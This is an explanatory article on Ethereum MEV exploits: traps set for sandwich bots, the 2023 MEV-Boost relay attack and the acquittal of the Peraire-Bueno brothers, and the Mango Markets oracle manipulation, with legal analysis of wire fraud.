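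He took 68 ether from Ethermine's bots within hours and another 35 soon afterwards. He also took smaller sums from about 17 other sandwich contracts. CoinDesk (2021) put his profit at about $250,000 and reported that he was unapologetic and compared DeFi to poker.

The developers of these bots had assumed that a token with the standard functions would do what the standard describes. Their programs calculated the amount due from the pool's formula and did not check how much arrived. The fix was simple, and the trap stopped working within days. According to *Your Sandwich Is My Lunch*, an article by the security firm Zellic, modern bots simulate the whole sandwich first and skip the trade if the simulation shows no profit.

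However, simulation shows what will happen only if the transactions run in the expected order and the contracts behave as they did in the test. In 2023 someone changed the order after the bots had committed to their trades, and in 2026 someone built contracts whose behaviour changed from one block to the next.

### Signing before seeing

The 2023 attack exploited the way MEV-Boost hands blocks to validators. The exchange has four steps:

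1. A builder sends a full block to a relay, along with the sum it will pay the validator.
2. The relay passes the validator the offered sum and the block's header, a short summary that identifies the contents without showing them.
3. The validator signs the header and returns it.
4. The relay publishes the full block to the network and sends the contents to the validator.

Once validators have signed, they can read the trades but have already committed to a block. Each participant still depends on others:

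| Who is at risk | What they rely on | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher | The builder keeps the bundle secret and in one piece | The builder wants to go on receiving bundles |
| Builder | The relay hides the block until the validator signs | The relay's reputation |
| Validator | The relay delivers a valid block on time, with the promised payment | The validator can stop using that relay |
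| Searcher and builder | The validator proposes the block it signed and no other | The relay's head start, and slashing |

Reputation can do little to restrain validators, because anyone with 32 ether to stake can become one without giving a name. Flashbots' *Post mortem* (2023), the developers' account of the attack, explains that MEV-Boost was meant to let builders sell blocks to validators without trusting them. If builders dealt only with validators they knew, small validators would earn less and large ones would gradually gain control of the network.

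Two safeguards were supposed to take the place of trust. The first was the relay's head start. In every slot, a group of other validators votes for the block it has received, and a validator who read the contents and then published a different block would be competing with the original, which the relay had already sent out. The second was slashing, the automatic loss of part of the stake, which Ethereum imposes on any validator who signs two different blocks for the same slot. The two signatures prove the offence.

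### 2 April 2023

On 16 March 2023, somebody registered a new validator using an account funded from Aztec, a privacy service. US prosecutors later charged two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, over the April 2023 attack that followed.

The validator's operator then had to wait for the validator's turn to propose a block. Validators learn of their turn a few minutes ahead, which left time to prepare the bait. The bait was at least eight transactions, according to the indictment, as quoted in Blockworks' *DOJ charges 2 brothers tied to $25M attack on MEV bots* (2024). Flashbots describes them as purchases in the public mempool with no limit on slippage.

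With no limit, several bots committed very large sums to sandwiching the bait and sent their bundles to a builder called builder0x69. The builder included the bundles in a block and passed the block to the ultra sound relay.

At 11:29 p.m. UTC the validator asked this relay for a header. A header's parent root field identifies the preceding block, and its state root field holds a fingerprint of the state that the new block should produce. The validator's operator set both fields to zero, signed the header and returned it.

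The relay's software checked that the signature was genuine but not that the signed header was valid. It tried to publish the block, but the network's nodes rejected it because of the two fields. The software then sent the block's contents to the validator, because it released them to anyone who had signed, whether or not the block had been published.

The operator could now read the bots' signed transactions and used them to build another block. This block kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales of the tokens the bots had just bought. The relay had not published a valid competing block for that slot, so the network accepted the operator's block.

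An example with invented numbers shows why this was so profitable. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH and 1,000,000 tokens, so each token is worth 0.001 ETH, and ignore fees. A bot spends 1,000 ETH and receives 500,000 tokens. The attacker, who had earlier bought 500,000 tokens for about 500 ETH, now sells them to the pool. The sale returns the pool to its starting balances, so the attacker receives the bot's 1,000 ETH. The bot is left with tokens worth 500 ETH at the original price, half of what it spent. In general, a bot that spends b in a pool holding x ether loses the fraction b ÷ (x + b). If the bot had spent 9,000 ETH, it would have lost 90 per cent.

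Prosecutors put the loss at about $25 million across three trading operations. Flashbots had estimated about $20 million the day after the attack. In the indictment, prosecutors called the tokens "particularly illiquid". The brothers' lawyers disputed this in the *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024), saying the tokens traded widely on several exchanges. Flashbots also describes the pools as relatively liquid.

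### What the bots' authors had assumed

According to the indictment, the bots' bundles made the purchases conditional on the bait, and then the bots' sales, following immediately. In its memorandum, the defence points out that the purchases went through without the bait, and argues that this should have been impossible if the trades were automated and the conditions existed.

This is probably because the conditions were instructions to the builder. Builders keep bundles intact only by agreement, and the blockchain does not record which transactions belonged together. Each transaction carries its own valid signature, so anyone who obtains it can put it in a block with different transactions around it. The bots' developers could have written the condition into the contracts that made the purchases, for instance by making the contracts check the pool's balances, but the check would have had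 to allow for every order in which an attacker might place other trades.

The bots' operators had assumed, without checking, that only people who would keep the bundle together would obtain their signed purchases. This was reasonable as long as the relay did its job. The relay's developers had assumed that a validator who returned a genuine signature had signed the header it had been offered.

### A penalty of one ether

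Ethereum's rules did penalise part of the attack. The validator had signed two different headers for one slot, the invalid one and its own. For this it lost about 1 of its 32 staked ether, then worth roughly $1,800, which was about one 14,000th of the takings.

The attacker's whole stake was worth less than $60,000, so even confiscating all of it would have taken back less than a quarter of one per cent of the $25 million. Much smaller thefts can also be profitable. With a fixed penalty of 1 ether, a validator that is sure to win the race profits from substitution whenever the stolen trades are worth more than 1 ether above the payment for an honest block.

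The penalty was small because it was designed to protect agreement about the ledger, which a lone validator who signs twice does little to threaten. Such a validator has often just run the same key on two machines by accident. An attack on the ledger would take many validators, so the penalty rises when many of them commit offences at around the same time, and can reach the entire stake. The penalty does not depend on what a validator gains from the contents of a block.

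In practice, the race had been the main protection for searchers. The attacker returned a header that the network would reject, which removed the other competitor and left only the penalty to pay.

The code therefore permitted this attack less clearly than it permits a sandwich attack. The relay's software released the block's contents and the network accepted the substitute block, but the protocol also penalised the validator that had proposed it. Somebody who holds that code is law could call the lost ether the price of a permitted move, while someone else could say that the penalty was too small but still shows that the move was forbidden.

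### Repairing the relays

The first public post about the attack appeared nearly seven hours after it happened. The ultra sound relay shut down at 7:47 a.m. UTC, followed by Flashbots' relay, and a fix was ready at 10:06. It made relays release a block's contents only after successfully publishing the block.

This also required relay operators to make their nodes check blocks before publishing them. Ordinary nodes pass blocks on before checking them fully, which speeds up the network. A relay that did so could still send out an invalid block's contents, and the validator could pick them up.

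That evening the developers found another way to carry out the attack. A validator with two slots in a row could sign a valid header for the first but return it too late for the block to be accepted. It would miss that slot, read the trades, and exploit them in the next. It would also avoid the 1 ether penalty, because signing one block in each of two slots is not an offence.

The relays responded by refusing to release block contents more than two seconds into a slot. Some honest validators then missed their slots, and the relays extended the limit to three seconds. Flashbots acknowledged that a relay cannot tell a dishonest delay from an innocent one. A validator may be far away, or may be waiting for builders to raise their bids.

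The repairs also slowed the delivery of ordinary blocks. Flashbots' *Note on increased number of forked blocks/missed slots* (2023) links the added delay to a rise in blocks that lost their place in the chain. Konstantopoulos and Neuder (2023) count five patches in the days after the attack. They attribute a brief period of instability on 6 April to the patches, together with existing network delays and validators' strategies. Blocks that drop out of the chain expose the private trades inside them, so some of the protection for searchers left other traders less protected.

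On 21 April, somebody claiming responsibility for the attack emailed three people who worked on Ethereum's security and block-building, and described another way for a validator to publish two conflicting blocks. In return for the details, the sender asked to be called "low-carb-crusader" instead of names like "sandwich the ripper". Miller (2023) reports in *Disclosure* that Flashbots' records show no use of this method. Flashbots (2023) then published three more faults, which a user called nrv had found between 23 and 26 April. One was a race condition in the step that releases a block's contents, meaning that the outcome depended on which of two operations finished first.

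The repaired relays still could not guarantee that validators would publish only the block they had signed. A validator could return a valid header, receive the contents, publish a substitute and accept the loss of one ether. The relay's head start made this likely to fail, but that head start could shrink. Flashbots considered withholding the contents from validators, but noted that a dishonest validator could still get the relay's block early by running its own nodes. With enough nodes, it might even control all of the relay's connections to the network. Flashbots recommended more research and advised searchers to consider how much their strategies exposed.

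### Bots that obey the wrong caller

Even a searcher whose bundles stay secret usually keeps working capital in a smart contract that anyone can call. The contract must recognise its owner's instructions, but it often has to accept calls from outsiders too, such as an exchange that may call it in the middle of a trade to collect payment. In September 2022 a bot known as 0xbadc0de lost 1,100 ether, hours after profiting from a user's attempt to swap tokens worth $1.85 million, according to Protos' *Blockchain predator 0xbadc0de becomes prey, loses 1,100 ETH* (2022).

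A bot's contract often identifies its owner by checking which account started the transaction. A trap-setter can get around this check with a bait contract that appears to offer a profitable trade. When the bot's operator starts a transaction to take the trade, the bait contract calls the bot's contract and instructs it to transfer its tokens. The check passes because the owner did start the transaction, so the transfer goes through. The bot's developer had assumed that every instruction within a transaction comes from the person who started it. Checking the immediate caller would have shown that this instruction came from the bait contract.

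A post on Flashbots' forum, *MEV Is a Trap and the Smartest Bots Are the Prey*, calls such traps MEV phishing. In *Insecurity Through Obscurity*, Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2025) found 104 of these attacks, with losses of about $2.76 million. They also built a tool, SKANF, that searches a contract's compiled code for such weaknesses. It flagged 1,046 of 6,554 bots and produced working exploits for 394 of them. The team tested these exploits on a private copy of the blockchain, and the potential losses came to $10.6 million.

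The larger count is less certain than the smaller one, because a flagged weakness may be impossible to exploit. The tool also misses some real weaknesses, since it flagged only 27 of the contracts hit in the known attacks.

Bot authors rarely publish their source code, and many scramble the compiled version so that rivals cannot copy their strategies. Scrambling also defeats most software that could have warned them of mistakes. In one case in the paper, a thief took 22 ether, then worth $51,056, from a scrambled contract by exploiting a well-known error. An existing tool had detected the flawed ownership check but rated the risk as low, because the scrambling hid the transfer that made the flaw dangerous.

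### JaredFromSubway

The bot known as JaredFromSubway has carried out an estimated 70 per cent of all sandwich attacks on Ethereum, according to *The Predator Becomes the Prey* (2026), a report by the security firm Blockaid. On 20 June 2026 the bot lost about $7.5 million to somebody who had spent the previous day letting it make winning trades.

The trap relied on token approvals. An approval, recorded in a token's contract, lets another contract withdraw up to a stated amount from the owner's balance. Many routine trades need one, and it lasts until the other contract uses it up or the owner cancels it.

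The bot granted approvals when it dealt with wrappers, contracts that take in a token and issue a substitute for it. It would approve a wrapper to withdraw, say, 1 WETH (ether in the form of a token), then have the wrapper take the WETH and issue the substitute. The bot traded the substitute through a series of pools and converted the proceeds back into WETH. A genuine wrapper uses up the approval when it takes the WETH. BlockSec's *~$18M Lost* (2026), another security firm's reconstruction, found that the bot never checked whether the approval had been used up and never cancelled what remained.

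The attacker built a small market of fake tokens and pools for the bot to trade in. CertiK's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis* (2026), a third reconstruction from blockchain records, counts 131 fake tokens, and BlockSec counts about 44 fake pools. The attacker set the prices so that a circular trade would make a real profit. In one leg of its first trade, the bot put in about 0.0074 WETH and got back about 0.0086. The wrapper used up the approval, as it should.

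After nearly a day of such trades, the attacker began to use a switch that worked for one block at a time. When the bot, the best-known front-runner on Ethereum, was about to trade, the attacker front-ran it by paying for a transaction that ran earlier in the same block and turned the switch on. For the rest of that block, the wrappers left the bot's WETH where it was and the approvals stayed open. The wrappers still paid the bot a small profit, so the trade looked like a success. Simulating the trade beforehand would probably not have helped, because the wrappers would have behaved normally in the simulation.

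The approvals grew with the size of the trades. Blockaid traced them from about 0.007 WETH to about 92 WETH per contract, and counted 423 approvals across 42 transactions. By CertiK's block numbers, the attacker collected them less than an hour after first using the switch. Then, in a single transaction, the attacker called a hidden withdrawal function on 66 of the fake tokens, 60 of which held approvals from the bot, and took 1,474.58 WETH, 2.87 million USDC and 2.04 million USDT.

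The bot's author had assumed that a profitable trade left no further risk. The program checked whether its balance had risen, but the balance does not show an open approval, which still exposes the bot to losses. The bot could have checked for any remaining approval after each trade and cancelled it, as BlockSec recommends. Each extra step costs gas, though, so searchers who pass nearly all their takings to builders and validators have a reason to omit such steps.

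The bot's operator put the loss at $15 million. BlockSec repeats that figure in its summary, but its own tracing accounts for only about half. Blockaid and CertiK also put the loss at $7.5 million, the better-supported figure. According to BeInCrypto's *Ethereum MEV King “Jaredfromsubway” Speaks Out After Massive $15 Million Exploit* (2026), the operator spoke of weeks of preparation by the attacker, offered to let the attacker keep half the money, and threatened legal action if the attacker did not return the rest within 48 hours. Every withdrawal used a permission that the bot had granted, so a legal claim would have to rest on how the attacker obtained those permissions.

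## The prosecution and acquittal of the Peraire-Bueno brothers

Federal prosecutors in Manhattan treated the April 2023 attack as fraud. *United States v. Peraire-Bueno* was the US government's first criminal case about MEV. It ended without a conviction after two and a half years because the judge found that prosecutors had not proved the kind of lie the offence requires.

### The charges

The indictment became public in May 2024, when Anton Peraire-Bueno was 24 and his brother James was 28. The Justice Department's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency* lists three charges: wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and conspiracy to commit money laundering. Prosecutors later replaced the indictment, and DL News' *Court dispatch* lists a fourth charge, conspiracy to receive stolen property. According to CoinLab's *Judge acquits Peraire-Bueno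 brothers in $25M Ethereum MEV case* (2026), the judgment that ended the case covers the original three charges and directs the clerk to close the file.

Wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money or property by false pretences, representations or promises, using electronic communications. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that an intention to deceive was enough, and held that there must also be a material falsehood, meaning one capable of influencing whoever receives it. Prosecutors therefore had to identify something false that the brothers had communicated and show that it could have affected a decision, not just that the brothers took the money unfairly or secretly.

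The laundering charge also depended on proof of the alleged wire fraud, because without that fraud there were no criminal proceeds to launder.

### The trial and the hung jury

In December 2024 the defence filed its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss*, but Judge Jessica Clarke let the case go to trial. A judge ruling on such a motion assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to the offence.

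In opening statements on 15 October 2025, prosecutor Ryan Nees described a "high-speed bait-and-switch" that the brothers had plotted for months, as Raymond reported in *Mistrial declared for MIT-educated brothers accused of $25 million cryptocurrency heist*. The defence did not deny that the brothers had carried out the strategy. Katherine Trefz, a lawyer for James, called it legitimate and in keeping with a very competitive market. In closing, the defence compared the strategy to stealing a base in baseball, according to Blockworks' *Reasoning by analogy*.

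To convict, the jurors had to agree that the brothers had intentionally made at least one false representation to get the money. After three days they sent Judge Clarke a note saying they were making no progress, several had lost sleep and half had broken down in tears the day before. Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November. One juror later told prosecutors that the difficulty had been the law: "Finding the appropriate standard was a struggle for us." IBTimes UK's *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial* reports both the note and the remark.

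A hung jury does not acquit anyone, so prosecutors could retry the brothers. By 12 November they had said they wanted a new trial in 2026, according to Law360's *USA v. PERAIRE-BUENO*. The defence asked Clarke to end the case herself. U.S. Code's *Rule 29. Motion for a Judgment of Acquittal* requires a judge to acquit where the evidence "is insufficient to sustain a conviction". The judge must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the prosecution and ask whether any reasonable jury could convict on it.

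Clarke heard both sides early in 2026 and granted the motion on 16 November. Prosecutors had suggested several things that could count as the lie, and she rejected them all.

### The bait transactions

Prosecutors argued that the bait was deceptive because it showed the traders' bots purchases that the brothers planned to replace with sales. The bots' owners testified that they would not have let their programs trade if they had known about the plan.

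Patrick Looby, a lawyer for James, answered at the hearing that the bait transactions contained no promise about their order relative to other trades. Clarke agreed. In her view, putting a transaction in the public mempool is not a promise that it will enter a block, as UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case*, a summary of CoinDesk's report, explains. It is even less of a promise that the transaction will get a place in a particular bundle.

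This fits how the mempool works. A pending transaction shows that an account has authorised a purchase on certain terms, if somebody includes it in a block. The sender can replace it until then, and it does not fix which transactions run before or after it. The brothers' bait purchases went through less than a minute after the attack. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), a law firm's account of the ruling, gives this as one of Clarke's reasons.

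The traders were misled in the everyday sense, because they thought they had found a careless buyer and did not know that the buyer was about to control the next block. But the brothers had only kept quiet about this, and American fraud law generally punishes silence only if the person had a duty to speak or if the silence made something he said a half-truth. Strangers in a mempool have no such duty to each other, and the traders had not told the people they sandwiched what they were doing either.

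Clarke also said that no trader who puts a transaction in the public mempool would agree to be sandwiched, according to the German news site BTC-ECHO. She was explaining why the bots' operators could not treat the bait as a promise to let them profit from it. But if posting an order does not mean agreeing to be sandwiched, bot operators also cannot defend sandwiching by claiming that ordinary victims consented when they set a slippage tolerance. The case was not about whether sandwich attacks are lawful, so her remark does not settle that question.

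### The zeros in the header

The validator had returned a signed block header with two fields set to zero, and the relay had released the block's contents in exchange. Prosecutors called this a lie to the relay. They said the zeros "poisoned" a block that the brothers were supposed to add to the blockchain without seeing its contents.

Clarke answered that the relay never checked the two fields, so the false values did not affect its behaviour. BTC-ECHO paraphrases her as requiring a deception that the victim relied on, but the test in *Neder* is looser and requires prosecutors to show only that a false statement could have influenced the victim.

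This looser test might have helped the prosecutors if the recipient had been human. A bank clerk who overlooked a false figure on a form could have noticed it and refused the loan, so the figure was still capable of influencing her. The relay's software had no step for examining the fields before it released the contents, so it would have accepted the signed header whatever the brothers had put in those fields.

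The fields did matter to Ethereum's nodes, which read them and correctly rejected the block as invalid. That rejection removed the competition for the brothers' own block. The plan needed the relay to ignore the zeros and the nodes to act on them, and the zeros misled neither.

The relay did check the signature and would have released nothing without a valid one, so the signature plainly influenced it. But the signature was genuine. It could only have been a lie if signing amounted to a promise that the brothers meant to break, and whether it did was the hardest question in the case.

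### The "honest validator"

The prosecutors' broadest argument was that the brothers, simply by acting as validators, had implied that they would behave as honest or legitimate validators do. This argument did not depend on any particular message. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an American advocacy group, called it the government's primary theory in a brief supporting the defence. The group submitted the brief as a "friend of the court" (amicus curiae), a role open to outsiders to a case. Inner City Press (2026) reported that Clarke accepted it on 2 January 2026.

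The brief mainly argued that validators lacked fair notice, since they had nothing to consult to learn what the government meant by "legitimate". A criminal law must make clear in advance what it forbids, and courts may not apply an old statute to conduct that neither its text nor earlier decisions had fairly covered. Anyone with enough ether can become a validator without accepting any terms. According to the DeFi Education Fund, Ethereum guides validators by profits and penalties and is designed on the assumption that they will act in their own interest.

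The closest precedent in the brief is *United States v. Matthews* (1986). Prosecutors had charged a man over a proxy statement, a document sent to shareholders before a vote, because it did not disclose an uncharged crime he had committed. The federal appeals court in New York held that he could not be prosecuted for this omission as long as no rule required him to disclose uncharged crimes. The brief likewise argued that nobody could be punished for failing to be a "legitimate" validator when no law or regulation required it.

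This is a good argument against the honest-validator theory, under which the brothers would have been punished for breaking an unwritten code, but it is weaker against the other two. Nobody needs a special regulation to know that lying to get money is illegal. As the prosecutor Danielle Kudla told the jury, this holds "on the phone, online, or on Ethereum". If the bait or the signature had been a false statement, the technology's novelty would not have excused it.

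Coin Center's *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno’s Objections to “Honest Validator” Theory* challenged the same part of the case. According to DL News, Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy think tank, accused the government of trying to "impose a novel and alien code of conduct" on validators. It warned that a conviction would discourage people from taking part in networks that use validators.

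Part of the dispute was over the word "honest". Ethereum's technical specification uses "honest validator" for one that follows the protocol as written. Engineers need the term to work out how many validators can misbehave, through malice or faulty equipment, before the network fails. The term describes how a validator behaves and doesn't imply that its owner has promised anything. The network is also designed to survive dishonest validators, so its design is poor evidence that everyone who joins has vouched for their own honesty.

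Kudla argued more concretely at the hearing that, although MEV-Boost had no terms of service, its specifications stated that the software was designed to stop validators from modifying blocks, and Flashbots had fixed the fault within 24 hours. Both facts are good evidence of what the designers intended. Clarke held that such documents described how the software worked and did not impose enforceable rules on its users, and that traders' own expectations of how a system would behave could not create a promise by somebody else.

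She distinguished going against the designers' intentions from committing fraud. Protos quotes her as writing that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit of MEV-Boost's 'design'", but she found that the brothers had carried it out without making a misrepresentation.

### Why terms of use would have mattered

The government's best precedents were spoofing cases, in which a trader places orders he intends to cancel, to give others a false impression of supply or demand. Courts have treated this as fraud even though the trader makes no statement other than the orders. The bait transactions resembled these orders because the brothers placed them for the bots to detect.

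In the spoofing cases, however, the exchange had rules. In *United States v. Bases* (2022), which the DeFi Education Fund cites, they required every order to represent a genuine intention to trade at the stated price and quantity. Without such a rule, a trader who places an order to buy 100 contracts commits only to buying them if the order is filled before he withdraws it. Under the rule, he also tells the market that he intends to trade, which is a lie if he plans to cancel.

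Clarke made the same distinction between regulated exchanges and Ethereum, which she called a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". On regulated exchanges, the rule against spoofing gives orders a meaning that everyone in the market has accepted. Prosecutors had no accepted text for Ethereum that they could use to show that the bait or the signature meant more than the software required.

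At the hearing, Clarke had asked whether the slashing penalty might take the place of such a text ("Does that operate like a rule?"), and Looby replied that it was only a "disincentive". In her ruling, Clarke largely accepted his answer. She held that prosecutors had not shown that a signature was a promise to publish a valid block, and that it could equally have been a commitment either to propose the block or to pay the penalty.

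### Was the signature a promise?

This is the most doubtful step in the ruling. MEV-Boost makes sense only if a signature commits the validator to something, and BTC-ECHO's otherwise approving report describes the signature as a binding promise to publish the block unchanged.

A promise does not need written terms. Someone who orders a meal in a restaurant, intending to leave without paying, deceives the owner even if nobody mentions payment, because everyone understands that ordering a meal means agreeing to pay for it. The Supreme Court held in *Durland v. United States* (1896) that mail fraud includes promises that the maker never intends to keep, and the wire-fraud statute expressly covers false promises. On this view, the brothers made a false promise when they signed, because they already planned to break it.

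It is hard to see the penalty as the price of an option not to propose the block. The penalty does not depend on what the block contains, and the protocol destroys the forfeited ether, so nothing goes to those who lost money. No trader would knowingly have sold the right to take $25 million for one ether. The idea that a person may either perform a duty or pay does have a respectable history, and the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1897 that a duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you break it. But even if that is right, a person can still commit fraud by pretending, when he makes the contract, that he intends to perform it.

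Three facts still favour Clarke's reading. The first is that the validator signed and returned an altered header for a block that could never be valid, not the builder's header. Anyone who read the signed header would have seen that it committed the validator to nothing useful. To find a promise to publish the builder's block, a court has to look beyond the header to what the relay's developers assumed it would contain.

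The restaurant comparison also depends on a settled custom that diners and restaurant owners share about what an order means, which a diner could not credibly deny. The traders who lost money in April 2023 made money by exploiting what other people's transactions revealed, so they could hardly point to a shared custom of respecting a transaction's purpose. There may have been a narrower custom among validators, builders and relays, but prosecutors had to prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and they offered mostly documents about software.

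Finally, the developers had relied on the relay's head start and the slashing penalty rather than on validators' word. The attack got past those protections much as a burglar gets past a lock, which defeats something the owner relied on but does not involve lying to him. The law has other offences for burglary, but prosecutors in this case had charged the brothers with an offence that requires a lie.

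The objection therefore explains why the conduct was wrong better than it proves wire fraud. It also raises a procedural doubt, because what a signature means to the people who use it looks like a question of fact, and Kudla argued that the jury should decide whether the brothers had defrauded anyone. Clarke had to read the evidence in the prosecution's favour and could have left that question to a second jury, but evidently thought there was too little evidence for any jury to resolve it against the brothers.

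### What Clarke did not decide

Clarke declined to say whether the conduct was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes", Protos reports. She noted that the brothers had concealed their plans, and that the appeals court above her does not treat conduct as fraud merely because it is contemptible.

The brothers might have been charged with computer hacking, but were not. The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the DeFi Education Fund argued that prosecutors were using wire fraud to get around that law's limits. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court read the act narrowly. A police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money, and the Court held that he had not broken the act, because he was entitled to use the database, even if not for that purpose. The brothers' position was arguably worse, because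 the relay was supposed to show a block's contents only to a validator that had committed to it, and they got the contents by sending a malformed header. On the other hand, the relay's software released the contents in reply to an ordinary request, which again raises the question of whether people have permission to do whatever code allows.

The ruling also leaves open what would happen if a validator had accepted written terms. Steptoe thinks binding terms might have brought the facts closer to spoofing. Suppose a relay required each validator to state when registering that it would publish only the blocks it had signed for. An operator who stated this while planning to publish a different block would have made a false promise, and months of preparation would be strong evidence of the plan. The promise would also have influenced the relay if the relay dealt only with validators that had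 made it.

Such terms would be hard to enforce against validators while they remain anonymous. But investigators identified the brothers, so written terms could have made a difference in this case.

Clarke's decision does not bind other judges, even in the same courthouse. It applies fraud law to the evidence from one trial, and a future prosecutor with better evidence of what validators understand a signature to mean could try the argument again.

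### Reactions to the case

Lawyers began drawing conclusions from the mistrial a year before the ruling. Elizabeth Roper, a partner at a large law firm, called it a signal that "code is law" had "some validity", according to Baker McKenzie's *Elizabeth Roper Quoted in Bloomberg Businessweek* (2025), but added that such arguments depend heavily on the facts. The mistrial was weak evidence for the argument's validity, because a deadlocked jury has not accepted either side's case, and the only juror whose explanation is on record described confusion about the legal standard.

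The acquittal does not support the slogan "code is law" either. If code were law, Clarke could have stopped once she knew that the network had accepted the brothers' block. Instead she examined whether each alleged statement was false, and would presumably have let the case go on if she had found one that was, whatever the software allowed. The code had also penalised the validator, but she did not treat the penalty as proof of a crime.

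Vitalik Buterin wrote during the trial, on 4 November 2025, that if one accepts that code is law, then both the traders and the brothers were playing a fair game. He also wrote that he was glad somebody was challenging the prosecution. The DeFi Education Fund quoted him as an expert who doubted the wisdom of the case. His first point was conditional, however, so people who reject the premise that code is law can accept it without thinking that anybody played fair.

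Cryptocurrency lawyers welcomed the defeat of the honest-validator theory. Anton Peraire-Bueno wrote on X that "it's a good story when the good guys win", Protos reported. Steptoe said that prosecutors need to identify a specific misrepresentation before calling new conduct fraud, and that defence lawyers should make them do it. BTC-ECHO concluded that traders will have to get most of their protection from better technology.

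### Why the government cannot appeal

The acquittal is almost certainly final. In *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977), as in the Peraire-Bueno case, the jury failed to agree and the trial judge then acquitted the defendants under Rule 29. The Supreme Court did not allow the government to appeal, because a successful appeal would have led to a second trial, and the Constitution forbids trying people again for an offence of which a court has acquitted them.

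The brothers are better protected from an appeal because the jury hung. If it had convicted them and Clarke had then set the verdict aside, the government could have appealed, since an appeals court that disagreed with her could have restored the verdict without a new trial.

Avraham Eisenberg's acquittal is less secure than the brothers'. A jury convicted him over his trades on the exchange Mango Markets, but a different judge acquitted him of wire fraud in May 2025. Prosecutors have appealed that decision, which Clarke relied on in her own. If they win, the brothers will stay acquitted, but Clarke's reasoning will lose much of its support, and the next validator who tries something similar could face a stronger case.

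## Mango Markets: borrowing against a manipulated price

The ruling that Judge Clarke relied on concerned a loan from a platform called Mango Markets. On 11 October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg, a cryptocurrency trader, borrowed more than $100 million from it against collateral whose price he had pushed up. Prosecutors said he never meant to repay the loan.

Mango Markets ran on Solana as a set of smart contracts. Holders of its token, MNGO, governed it by voting. Users could deposit assets for others to borrow and trade perpetual futures, contracts that gain or lose value with the price of a token and never expire. Each contract has a buyer, who profits if the price rises, and a seller, who profits by the same amount if it falls. One of the contracts tracked the price of MNGO itself.

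Mango Markets counted paper gains as collateral, so a user with a winning position could borrow other people's deposits against those gains and withdraw the borrowed funds without closing the position.

### The trades of 11 October 2022

Judge Arun Subramanian of the federal court in Manhattan described the trades in his opinion of 23 May 2025. Eisenberg funded two accounts with about 5 million USDC each. One account then sold the other several hundred million MNGO contracts at about four cents, so he held both sides of the same bet and could neither gain nor lose on it overall.

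He then bought MNGO on the three exchanges that supplied prices to the platform's oracle. The token was thinly traded, so his purchases raised its price many times over within minutes. The account that had bought the contracts now showed a very large profit. Eisenberg borrowed against it, taking other users' deposits.

When the price of MNGO came back down, the account that had sold the contracts moved into profit, and Eisenberg borrowed against that one too. More than $100 million left the platform in about half an hour. In the indictment, *United States of America v. Avraham Eisenberg* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2023), prosecutors put the total at roughly $110 million.

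### How a higher price raised the borrowing limit

An example with round numbers shows how this worked. Suppose each account starts with 5 million USDC, and the first buys 500 million contracts from the second at $0.04. If the oracle price is P, then in millions of dollars

buyer's account = 5 + 500 × (P − 0.04)

seller's account = 5 − 500 × (P − 0.04).

Suppose also that the platform lends up to half of what an account is worth. (Mango Markets used a more complicated formula, with a different weight for each asset.)

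| Oracle price | Buyer's account | Seller's account | Buyer can borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.04 | $5 million | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| $0.05 | $10 million | $0 | $5 million |
| $0.10 | $35 million | −$25 million | $17.5 million |
| $0.50 | $235 million | −$225 million | $117.5 million |

Every extra cent on the price adds $2.5 million to the borrowing limit. But the two accounts together are always worth $10 million, because the buyer gains what the seller loses. Once the price passes five cents, the seller's account is empty and any further profit in the buyer's account is a claim the seller will never settle, yet the platform still lends real assets against it.

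At a price of 50 cents, the trader borrows $117.5 million and abandons both accounts. He loses the $10 million he deposited and whatever he loses on the tokens he bought to raise the price. If that second loss is also $10 million, his profit is $97.5 million. In practice, he can borrow no more than other users have deposited.

If the price then falls to two cents and the seller's position is still open, the seller's account is worth $15 million and the seller can borrow $7.5 million against it. A lending platform normally tries to close losing positions early. Here, that would have required someone to take over a bet against hundreds of millions of tokens while their price was rising fast.

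### What the designers had assumed about prices

The contract correctly calculated that the account was worth more than the loan at the oracle's price, which was all the collateral check required. The contract could not detect that the same man had taken both sides of the bet and had moved the price himself.

Taking prices from three exchanges is a sensible defence against a fault or a freak trade on one of them. It doesn't stop a manipulator who can afford to move the price on several at once, which is often possible with an obscure token. The designers had also valued the whole position at the latest market price, which is what the last few tokens sold for. No buyer would have paid close to that for hundreds of millions of them.

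Oracle manipulation was an old technique by then. In February 2020 an attacker took a flash loan of 7,500 ether and spent 900 of it on sUSD, a token meant to be worth one dollar, in a thin market that the lending platform bZx used as a price source. This more than doubled the price of sUSD there. The attacker bought more sUSD elsewhere at the normal price for about 3,518 ether, deposited all the sUSD as collateral at the inflated price, and borrowed 6,796 ether. After repaying the flash loan, the attacker had 2,378 ether left. All of this happened in one transaction, so the attacker risked almost nothing.

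Eisenberg could not use a flash loan, because he had to trade on outside exchanges, including AscendEX, a company that matches orders on its own computers. So he needed his own money, and he had to keep the price up long enough for the oracle to record it and for the withdrawals to go through. During that time, other holders of MNGO could have sold to him at the high price.

One common remedy is to use an average price over a period. If the price jumps to m times its old level P₀ and stays there for a time t within an averaging period T, the average becomes

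P₀ × [1 + (m − 1) × t ÷ T].

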